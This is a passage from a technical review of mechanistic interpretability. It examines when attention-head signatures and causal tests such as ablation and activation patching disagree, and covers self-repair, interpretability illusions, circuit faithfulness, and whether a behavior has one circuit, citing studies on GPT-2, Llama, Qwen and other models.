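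### Signatures without effects

Researchers had found that signatures can mislead before they began studying attention heads in language models. In image classifiers, some units look important because they respond mainly to one class of image, such as cats. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues found that this selectivity was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell when they ablated a unit. Later that year, Bolei Zhou and colleagues confirmed the result for overall accuracy, but found that selectivity predicted well how much an ablation reduced accuracy on particular classes. A signature can therefore seem unrelated to a model's performance because the researcher has measured too broad an effect.

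Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, report a small, clear case in which a signature and a causal test disagreed. TabPFN-2.5 predicts a missing value in a table from other rows, and the part they studied has three attention heads in each of its 18 layers. They measured selectivity by normalized entropy, which is 0 when a head attends to one place and 1 when it spreads its attention evenly. On a task where the target was $a \times b + c$, two of the first layer's three heads had the same low entropy of 0.22. Ablating one of them, Head 2, changed predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the effect of ablating any other head, while ablating the other, Head 0, had almost no effect.

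Selectivity is a weak signature because it measures how narrowly a head attends, not what it attends to. The study also covers only two synthetic datasets, but it shows that a causal test can distinguish two heads that a signature cannot. The causal tests also gave different results from each other. Ablation distinguished Head 2 from the other heads, while patching gave all three heads similar peak effects in later layers, between 0.20 and 0.23 standard deviations.

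Some signatures come from outside the model. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) uses resemblance to human brain activity. The researchers recorded people's brain activity with scalp electrodes during a task that involved completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. Language models did a text version of the task. For each attention head, the researchers measured how much its output differed between each pair of the eight patterns, and correlated those differences with the corresponding ones in the brain recordings. They also estimated how much patching each head helped the model find the right answer.

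The two scores were almost unrelated across 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their rank correlation averaged 0.017 and never exceeded 0.077. The scores could still agree on the top few heads despite such low correlations, so the ablations are more informative. The researchers removed heads in order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing the same number of random heads. Removing heads by patching score lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than random removal. Removing them by brain score lowered it by at most 12.8 points more, and only after about a quarter of the heads were gone. The patching score had the same built-in advantage as the function-vector score did in Yin and Steinhardt's ablations. Brain resemblance still carried some information, since removing heads by brain score lowered accuracy more than random removal in 15 of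 the 17 models.

Many of the most brain-like heads attended to the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA, and people tended to look at the same symbol. Pinier and colleagues call these novelty heads. Removing the 800 of Llama-3.1-70B's 5,120 heads that best fit this pattern lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it below 50%. On seven of eight further tasks, removing novelty heads did less damage than removing random heads, and on the eighth it did about the same.

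The novelty heads may still have an effect even though removing them does less damage than removing random heads. A random set of 800 heads will probably include some that nearly every task depends on, and a ranking by signature may leave those out.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found something similar in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched known cases of one gene regulating another, and measured how well the model predicted which genes would change when an experimenter suppressed a given gene, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Masking the top 50 heads lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not statistically significant, while masking 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697,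 a very small but significant drop.

This prediction score may be a poor measure of what the heads do. Masking all 18 heads in one layer left the score at exactly 0.704. When Kendiukhov measured changes in the model's logits instead, masking the top-ranked heads had 23 times the effect of masking the same number of random heads. The heads with the signature therefore look unimportant by one measure of the output and very important by another, much as the class-selective image units did.

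### Effects without signatures

*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of masking its retrieval heads with that of masking 23 random sets of heads, an unusually large number. The retrieval heads were the 16 heads in Llama-3.1-8B that attend most from a question to its answer in a long text when the question and the text are processed separately. Masking them lowered the model's score on a 32,000-token reading test from 82.5 to 54.4. Each random set replaced every retrieval head with another head from the same layer.

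| Model | No masking | 16 retrieval heads masked | Median of 23 random sets | Range of random sets | Random sets that did as much damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 | 52.6 to 85.5 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 | 52.8 to 71.2 | 0 |

The signature identified heads that matter, since masking them usually did much more damage than masking random heads. But masking three of the random sets hurt Llama at least as much. The researchers then examined the five most damaging random sets and found that each contained head 8.9 or head 8.11, both in layer 8. No other random set contained either head. Masking 8.9 alone lowered the score by 16.9 points, and masking 8.11 alone lowered it by 10.3, although the second result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Masking six other heads from the random sets, one at a time, lowered the score by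 less than one point each.

Head 8.9 therefore has a large effect even though it is not among the 16 heads with the strongest signature. The experiment does not show what the head does. It might retrieve information in a way that the attention score misses, or do something more general that the model needs for any long text.

The result also matters for ablation studies that use only a few random controls. About one in five of these random sets contained a critical head. Researchers who drew one of them as their only control could have concluded that the retrieval heads were no more important than random heads.

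Inputs can show the same mismatch. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on elliptic curves, which are defined by a type of cubic equation. The model reads 128 numbers computed from a curve, $a_1$ to $a_{128}$, and predicts with more than 98% accuracy whether the curve's rank is 0 or 1. Rank measures how rich the curve's set of rational solutions is.

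Konda compared the attention each input receives with the effect of patching that input from a rank-0 curve into a rank-1 curve. The patching effect is the share of the difference between the outputs for the two curves that the patch recovers.

| Input | Patching effect | Attention from one first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| $a_{31}$ | 0.034 (highest) | below 0.01 |
| $a_{13}$ | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| $a_{19}$ | 0.022 | 0.029 |
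| $a_{11}$ | below 0.01 | 0.101 (highest) |

This head gives almost no attention to the most influential input and the most attention to an input with little influence. A small attention weight can accompany a large contribution, as in Gema and colleagues' "Yuki" example. The attention figures come from only one head, and other heads may also read $a_{31}$. The comparison covers inputs, not components, so it cannot show that choosing heads by their attention would give the wrong ones.

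Attention did identify the right kind of input. The model attended mostly to inputs at prime-numbered positions, and seven of the ten inputs with the largest patching effects were at prime positions. Attention was unreliable only for choosing among the prime positions.

### Heads whose importance depends on the intervention

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared heads that help a model perform a task with heads that represent the task in a stable way. They used seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, each in three formats: English examples, examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Their causal score was essentially the function-vector score that Yin and Steinhardt used.

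The other score was computed without intervention, by comparing each head's outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts. A head scored high if prompts about the same relation produced similar outputs whatever their format. The "concept" here is a relation between words, whereas in the copying study it was a multi-token word.

The table gives the number of heads that the two lists shared, with the number expected by chance in brackets.

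| Model | Total heads | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 (0.4) | 12 (2.4) | 28 (9.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 4 (0.5) | 15 (3.2) | 39 (12.8) |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 (0.1) | 1 (0.5) | 6 (2.0) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 (0.1) | 3 (0.5) | 13 (2.0) |

The two scores are related, but they disagree most about which heads rank highest. The top-100 lists share about three times as many heads as chance would predict in three of the models, and nearly seven times as many in the fourth. The top-10 lists never share more than one head, so Opiełka and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of head are largely distinct is a fair description of the very top of the rankings.

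The concept heads can also change what a model writes, even though patching mostly failed to identify them. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B a prompt that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, followed by the word "salty". The model favored the French translation and gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of only 2%. For each set of heads, the researchers then summed the heads' outputs on antonym prompts and inserted the sum into the model.

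| Format of the antonym prompts | Effect of the concept heads' output | Effect of the function-vector heads' output |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" rises by 49 points | "sweet" rises by 56 points |
| French examples | "sweet" rises by 54 points | The first tokens of French antonyms rise by up to 31 points |
| Multiple choice | "sweet" rises by 35 points | An opening bracket rises by 53 points |

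This is a single example from the layer where each intervention worked best. Across the wider set of tests, function-vector heads usually had a larger effect when the formats matched, while concept heads had smaller but more consistent effects across formats. The concept heads did little when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they seem able to strengthen a task already present but not to start one. The patching test measures whether a head can restore a task to a prompt that lacks it, which would explain why these heads scored low.

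Ablation gave a different result in Pinier and colleagues' pattern-completion study, which used a similar concept score. Removing the top-scoring heads reduced performance by up to 20.7 points more than removing random heads. The tasks differ, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But the model may still need a head that cannot supply a missing task on its own.

### The cases side by side

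| Study | Signature | Causal test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feucht and colleagues | Attention to the next token | Patching, for token copying | Correlation of 0.63 in Llama-2-7b |
| Feucht and colleagues | Attention to the end of a word | Patching, for concept copying | Correlation of 0.44 in Llama-2-7b |
| Opiełka and colleagues | Similar outputs for the same relation in any format | Patching, for learning from examples | Top-20 lists share 0 to 4 heads |
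| Pinier and colleagues | Resemblance to human brain activity | Patching, for completing patterns | Average correlation of 0.017 across 17 models |
| Gupta and colleagues | Concentrated attention | Ablation, for predicting table values | Only one of two equally selective heads matters |
| Kendiukhov | Attention that matches known gene regulation | Masking, for predicting gene changes | No significant loss from the top 50 heads, and a small loss from 20 random heads |
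| Ma and colleagues | Attention from a question to its answer | Masking, for reading long texts | More damage than 20 of 23 random sets in Llama, and all 23 in Qwen |
| Konda | Attention to an input | Patching inputs, for predicting rank | The most influential input gets under 1% of one head's attention |

There is no general rate of disagreement, and averaging these results would not produce one. Only some of the studies use both scores to look for the same function. The amount of overlap also depends on the cutoff. In Llama-3.1 8B, the lists that Opiełka and colleagues compared share 5% of their heads at the top 20 and 28% at the top 100. Different interventions on the same heads can give different results, as they did in TabPFN. Several of the cases are single striking examples, which show that a mismatch is possible but not how common it is.

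## When does a causal test point to the wrong component?

A causal test can miss a component that the model relies on, or credit one that has little to do with the behavior. Comparisons between signatures and causal tests usually overlook this and treat the causal test as the right answer. Some of these errors come from bugs and poor measurements, and others from how networks respond to an intervention. Most are fairly easy to check for.

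### Ablating the wrong thing

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited one of the field's simplest experiments, deleting each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn and measuring how much worse the model gets at copying. Each prompt has four common words, a period, and the first three words again. After "lamp river stone cloud. lamp river stone", the model should write "cloud".

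The first problem was in the code. An attention layer in GPT-2 small joins the outputs of its twelve heads, $z_1$ to $z_{12}$, and multiplies them by one shared matrix. With $W_O^{(h)}$ for the part of the matrix that applies to head $h$, the layer's output is

$$o = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

Ablating the third head means setting $z_3$ to zero. The code that Huang examined instead set the third of twelve equal slices of $o$ to zero. Each entry of $o$ can include contributions from all twelve heads, so the code removed a little of every head's contribution and left most of the third head's in place.

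Both versions run without errors and produce a ranking of heads, but the two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated ($r$ = 0.057), and the top-five lists shared no heads. The same happened in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model ($r$ = 0.001, again with no shared heads). Huang found the faulty version in an existing project, and the mistake is easy to make. A short test catches it by confirming that the intervention changes only the chosen head's values before the mixing step and that the original output returns exactly when the intervention is switched off.

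The second problem was the measure of performance. GPT-2 small copied the right word 99.5% of the time and solved none of the addition problems that Huang used for comparison. An ablation can't lower an accuracy of zero, and when accuracy is near 100%, an ablation could cut the probability of the right word from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing accuracy, because that word would still be the model's first choice. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which registers changes in both cases.

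She then picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the chosen five.

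The selected heads in GPT-2 small matter for copying, but their effect may not be specific to it. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by only 0.139 nats, which implies that ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the sums by about 0.27 nats. About 8% of random sets showed a gap at least that large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts for each task, the gap shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. The selected heads were clearly more important for copying than for addition in DistilGPT2, but not in GPT-2 small, where most of the earlier work on induction heads in this model family took place.

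### Five heads without the induction signature

Huang's five heads are 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. None of them is one of the model's induction heads, even though the task is a minimal test of induction. *Interpretability in the Wild* ranked heads 5.5 and 6.9 near the top for the induction signature, and *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) names 5.5, 5.8 and 5.9 as induction heads.

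Three of the five heads cannot be the later half of an induction circuit, because they are in the first layer and no earlier head can tell them which token came before each position. Head 0.10 has a related role, since it helps GPT-2 small detect repeated names, and it may do something similar for repeated words. The other early heads could supply information that the induction heads need. They could also supply something the model needs for any text, which would explain the damage to addition. Deleting a first-layer head can do broad harm because every later layer can use its output. Zero ablation probably adds to this harm by also removing the head's average output. Huang did not repeat the experiment with mean ablation.

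Huang's ablations do not show that GPT-2 small copies without its induction heads. Huang ablated one head at a time, so the other induction heads may have made up for each loss, as seems to have happened in Bajaj and colleagues' Llama model. Single-head ablation ranks heads by how hard they are to replace, not by whether they copy the word. Ablating induction heads 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9 together on the same prompts would help show whether they do the copying, and path patching could show whether the early heads act through them.

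Huang claims only that the five heads have a larger effect than the controls, and that this effect holds on new prompts. She says she has not shown that the heads compute induction.

### Backup components and self-repair

Some heads are hard to detect by ablation because other components make up for their loss. *Interpretability in the Wild* found the first well-known case, the backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) then reported that when a model recalled facts, ablating an entire attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so it might be expected to encourage backups.

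*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for single heads in Pythia-1B, over a million tokens of text. The idea is to compare what a head contributes directly to a token's logit with how far the logit falls when the head is gone:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct contribution lost} - \text{fall in the logit}$$

If a head adds 2.0 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed this self-repair, though ablating them still left a small drop. Self-repair happens partly because the model rescales the residual stream before computing logits, so deleting one contribution can enlarge the others.

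This error can be large. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so ablating only the name movers or only the backups would make that group look unimportant.

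Their remedy is to ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the heads it might be backing up. With $S$ for those heads and $\mathcal{E}$ for the size of the change in the model's output, the score for head $u$ is

$$\text{backup score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\text{ablate } u \text{ after removing } S) - \mathcal{E}(\text{ablate } u \text{ alone})$$

A backup head scores high because its effect grows once the name movers are removed. The score ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary ablation and 50% for guessing. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups seem to respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

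The method performs less well elsewhere. Its scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. It also requires the researcher to know the main heads already. This may be unavoidable, since Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement made on single components of the intact model.

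Patching one place at a time has a similar blind spot. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) screened 185 runs and found that single-site patching often constrained the interaction between sites far more weakly than patching them jointly. A researcher can look for an interaction by comparing the effect of changing both components with the effects of changing each one:

$$\text{interaction} = \text{effect}(a, b) - \text{effect}(a) - \text{effect}(b)$$

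If ablating $a$ lowers the logit difference by 0.3, ablating $b$ leaves it unchanged, and ablating both lowers it by 2.0, the interaction is 1.7. Measuring the interaction takes only a few extra runs for one pair, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of components.

The term "backup" may also be misleading. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the apparent response to damage is a relationship that already exists in the intact model. On this account, some later units always counteract an earlier one. Weakening the earlier unit also weakens the counteracting effect, which looks like repair to the researcher.

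Deleting a unit cannot distinguish the two accounts, because it tests only one point. Ahmad and colleagues instead set the earlier unit to a range of values while a model judged whether statements were true. If the unit's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on a matched statement with the opposite answer, setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

The dose is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the unit no longer favors either answer, and −1 when the unit has its value from the opposite statement. Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to the average, 2, gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, so zero ablation here pushes the unit well past its value for the false statement instead of just removing the signal. With resampling, the dose depends on which other text supplies the value. Two researchers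 who "ablate" the same unit can therefore give it quite different doses.

If later units switched on only after damage, their contribution should stay flat and then jump. If the relationship is always there, the contribution should change steadily with the dose:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

$E_r$ is what unit $r$ contributes to the right answer, and a unit with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. Across four models, 68 of 81 later units had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a name, seven of the ten heads the test could reach followed the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

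This fits the finding by Gong and colleagues that the backups' response grows gradually as more name movers are removed. I would not extend it to all self-repair yet, because the main experiments cover one true-or-false task and the researchers chose units whose output favored or suppressed words about truth. On either account, a single ablation understates what the earlier component contributes, and repeating the ablation at several strengths measures that contribution more accurately.

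### Effects where there is nothing to decide

A head can also look important at a decision because it affects the model's output everywhere. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, studied how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The first letter of a code, such as the N in N18.9, indicates a broad area of medicine, so the model chooses the area at a single token. Saha Roy measured a head's importance by how much ablating it reduced the model's preference for the letter the model wrote over the alternatives. He ablated the most promising heads and estimated the effects of the rest from gradients.

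The control repeated the procedure at random points in the model's written reasoning, where it was not choosing a code, with a random letter in place of the decision. Of the model's 1,600 heads, 309 significantly supported the random letter and 282 significantly opposed it, even after a standard correction for testing many heads at once. These effects are probably real, but they have nothing to do with the diagnosis. Some heads sharpen or flatten the model's preferences among letters wherever they act, which shifts any comparison between letters.

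Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's importance at these null positions:

$$I_{\text{decision-specific}} = I_{\text{decision}} - I_{\text{null}}$$

When half of the null positions served as the "decisions" and the other half as the control, no head was significant, as expected. For the first letter, the ten most important heads kept their ranks after the correction. The correction matters more for weak effects and for claims about how many heads take part.

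Even with the correction, 429 heads significantly supported the choice of first letter and 546 opposed it. Together these are most of the model's heads, so statistical significance is a poor test of whether a head belongs to a circuit. Effect size is more informative, since ablating just the top eight heads removed 62% of the model's preference for the letter. Very small effects are also doubtful because the hardware made identical runs differ slightly, and Saha Roy could not distinguish a single head's effect from zero if it was below about 0.14 nats.

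### Patches that work by a dormant route

An intervention can put a network into a state that it never reaches on its own, and how later layers respond to that state may be poor evidence of how the model normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that such interventions can activate hidden pathways. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explained how this can happen when researchers patch part of an activation.

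Researchers do this because one component can carry several kinds of information. They choose a direction $v$ that they think holds the relevant kind, and copy only the activation's value along it from input A to input B:

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

To test whether a direction $v$ matters, researchers can run a model on one input and replace the activation's component along $v$ with its value from another input. If the output changes as expected, they tend to conclude that the model stores the relevant information along $v$. This conclusion can be wrong, because $v$ can be a mixture of two directions that are unrelated in normal use. The activation differs between the inputs along the first direction, which does not affect later computation, and is the same for both inputs along the second, which can change the output. Since $v$ combines the two, the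 difference along the first direction causes the replacement to also shift the activation along the second, and this shift changes the output.

Take an activation with two entries. The first is 1 on input A and −1 on input B, and no later component uses it. The second is 0 on both inputs, though the output would change if it rose. Let $v$ point equally along both, so $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching from A into B gives

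$$(-1,\,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,\,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,\,1)$$

The second entry is now 1, a value it had on neither input, and the output changes. The patch appears to have carried information from A. Copying the entire activation would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example of this in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model chooses between two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect. In an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit, DAS found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching this direction scored 46.7% on their measure of the effect, while patching the layer's entire activation scored −8%. They expect such misleading directions to be common in MLP layers between two communicating components, and consider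 patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attribute the examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

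In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a check that does not depend on who is right. They prove that the effects of separately patching an activation's perpendicular parts add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole activation. In the example above, patching along the other diagonal gives (0, −1), which cancels the first patch. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if something else in the activation has an opposing effect on the output.

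A direction found by DAS often has a larger effect than copying the entire state, because the usual DAS training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, one learned direction in the model's final state moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state did. In tests on fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it aimed for the effect of switching the input. Most of the excess disappeared, which shows that it came mainly from the method.

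A researcher who patches a learned direction should therefore also patch the full activation at the same place. If patching the direction has a larger effect, the difference is not evidence that the direction captures the concept especially well. Nor does it prove that the direction is meaningless, since models can contain parts that really oppose each other, such as name movers and negative name movers.

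### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Testing an entire circuit means replacing the signals from everything outside it, so the circuit runs on inputs it would not normally receive. Nainani and colleagues found a case where this replacement gave the circuit the answer. They tested GPT-2 small's name-choosing circuit on sentences that repeat both names, such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the station. Anna was happy. Tom gave a ring to". The circuit's supposed algorithm discards repeated names, so it should fail on these sentences.

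The circuit did better than the full model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. With a third "Anna", it scored 3.17 against 1.23. The ablation caused this by blocking every route into the heads that detect repeats except the one from the second "Tom", so the circuit could only suppress "Tom". In the full model, one of the heads that carry this signal splits its attention between the two names. A faithfulness score well above 1 (here 1.29 and 2.59) is the warning sign, and comparing attention patterns in the circuit and the full model reveals the cause.

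Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked how often such distortions make faithfulness favor the wrong circuit. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, using two scores. The faithfulness score, $F$, measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's. The other score, $Q$, is usually the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. If $B$ is the circuit with the higher $Q$ and $W$ the one with the lower, faithfulness misranks them when

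$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

They first generated circuits by swapping randomly chosen components of published circuits for components outside them. They used no search algorithm, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. They then varied what replaced the signals from outside the circuit when computing $F$, and left $Q$ unchanged. The table gives the percentage of pairs that faithfulness misranked.

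| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Completing a range of years (Greater-Than) | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing a Python docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Writing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, where the second year has to be later than the first, faithfulness with zero ablation ranked pairs of circuits about as well as chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit that faithfulness ranked higher scored 25.5 percentage points lower on average than the other, compared with 1.2 points under resampling. On the name task, however, mean ablation misranked more pairs than zero ablation.

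Circuits found by automated methods had the same problem. Geng and colleagues ran ACDC, edge attribution patching, a refinement of it called EAP-IG, and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% (Edge-SP) and 24.4% (EAP-IG) of pairs of circuits found by the same method. Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of one or two points. Under zero ablation, the rates rose to between 37.6% and 44.1%, and the average loss for Edge-SP reached nearly 12 points. Two other common faithfulness scores did no better overall.

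To test whether the replaced signals caused the misrankings, the researchers selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on two separate sets of prompts. They kept both circuits fixed and restored the full model's signals on some of the connections outside them. For each pair, they tried up to 50 selections of connections on one set of prompts, then checked any selection that worked on the other set. This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

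That is good evidence that the replacements contributed to these errors. But the method is not a general repair, because the search began with pairs whose correct order was already known and counted a pair as repaired if any one of the selections worked on both sets of prompts. The search also included only misranked pairs, so it does not show how often the same treatment would spoil a correct ranking. And the restored signals may have given a circuit information it could not have computed itself.

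The larger limitation is that $Q$ judges which circuit is "worse" by behavior, and a circuit can match the full model's answers by a different mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. $Q$ also uses resampling, so the comparison counts resampling as correct by design. Zero ablation disagrees with $Q$ about half the time on Greater-Than, which clearly shows that the two interventions favor different circuits, but not which one is right. The resampling column is therefore the fairest test of the score, because both measures use the same kind of replacement there. It also has the lowest misranking rates.

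## Does a behavior have a single circuit to find?

Under the mechanistic criterion, researchers must verify the mechanism behind a behavior, which assumes that the behavior has a single mechanism. Since 2025, several studies have found many different circuits or algorithms that pass the same test in the same network. A circuit that passes may therefore be only one of many candidates.

### Driving repeated searches apart

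Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that perform the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Their search method gives each connection, or edge, a score $l_e$ and converts it into a probability $\sigma(l_e)$ of keeping that edge. It then adjusts the scores so that the kept edges are few and can solve the task, while the rest of the model cannot. Dropped edges carry zero, so the kept edges have to solve the task without any signal from the others.

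To find a second subgraph, the researchers repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first one, $R$:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the search's other goals. The table shows the two subgraphs they found. Accuracy is how often the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

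| | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the subgraph alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two subgraphs share 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, or 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is about twice what chance predicts, even though the search penalized sharing. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call it close to chance. On other benchmark tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every subgraph scored above 91%.

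The researchers ran 20 searches on the indirect-object task. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of the resulting subgraphs, only 11 appeared in all of them. The researchers treat this as evidence against a common core. However, 20 random subgraphs of this size would almost certainly share no edges, and the 11 shared edges alone solve the task more than 90% of the time. This looks like a small core surrounded by edges that vary from search to search.

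Three of the 11 edges are enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a path from the input to the first MLP block, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output. To test whether the model needs these edges, the researchers removed them from the otherwise intact model.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
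| All three | 31.2% |

No single edge is indispensable, as Chen and colleagues conclude, but the model fails when any two are removed. Removing the last two edges together lowers performance by 68.4 percentage points, while the effects of removing each one separately add up to 0.3 points. It is unclear why, since the edges form a single path and removing one should already break it.

The researchers also barred the search from using any of the three edges, and it found no subgraph that scored above 80% on the whole task. When they split the task by the order of the names, it found small, accurate subgraphs for each half. But splitting the task makes it easier. When every sentence looks like "Anna and Tom went to the station. Tom gave a ring to", the answer is always the first name, and in the other half of the task it is always the second. A subgraph could succeed by copying the name from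 a fixed position, without detecting which name repeats. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model can do the original task without the core.

### Does the intact model use both subgraphs?

Chen and colleagues distinguish their result from backup behavior, in which some heads do little until a researcher ablates the main ones. They argue that their subgraphs are all present and active in normal operation. But they tested each subgraph with the rest of the model set to zero, which is further from normal operation than ablating a few heads. The test shows that each subgraph can do the task, but not whether the intact model does it that way.

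A search that can choose any 1,200 of about 32,500 edges has so many options that it may assemble a computation the intact model never performs. The search doesn't change any weights, but deleting signals changes the input to every remaining component.

The three-edge subgraph may be an example. Head 10.7 is one of the model's negative name movers, so it normally lowers the logit of the right answer. In the three-edge subgraph, nothing that could distinguish one position from another reaches the head's queries or keys, so it should attend evenly to the whole sentence. If it still lowers the logit of each name it reads, it will lower the repeated name's logit about twice as much, leaving the right name with the higher logit. That would explain the high accuracy, but the head would be favoring the answer it normally suppresses.

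The model's accuracy without each subgraph is also evidence against the two working independently. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, yet accuracy falls to about chance. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or B works only when the rest of the model is turned off.

Chen and colleagues also give a proof that circuits with little overlap should exist. If the edges' contributions to the output roughly add up, many different subsets of edges will have nearly the same total, because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of edges. Small differences between totals don't change the answer if the top token leads by a wide enough margin. For example, if it always leads by at least 3 logits, any subset that changes every logit by less than 1.5 gives the same answer. The proof assumes that the model is approximately linear on the task, and it too concerns which subsets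 would give the right answer, not which ones the model uses.

Stricter tests produce more similar circuits. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4% when they only had to choose the right name, and by 34.0% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token. The ACDC runs differed only in the order in which the method considered the heads. When signals from an altered prompt replaced the dropped edges, all the circuits shared 174 edges, about half of the 353 in the average circuit. Under zero ablation, the shared edges made up only about 14% of the average circuit. Different runs still gave different circuits under every setting, but the most extreme results depend on zero ablation and a lenient score.

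Three experiments would help show whether a search has found a computation or built one:

- Run the same search on a model with random weights. If it finds an accurate subgraph there, accuracy says little about what a trained model does.
- Compare each component's attention and output in the subgraph with those in the intact model on the same prompts.
- In the intact model, patch only A's edges with signals from another sentence, then only B's, then both. If the model uses both subgraphs, each patch should move the answer in the direction that the subgraph predicts.

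### Small networks with thousands of explanations

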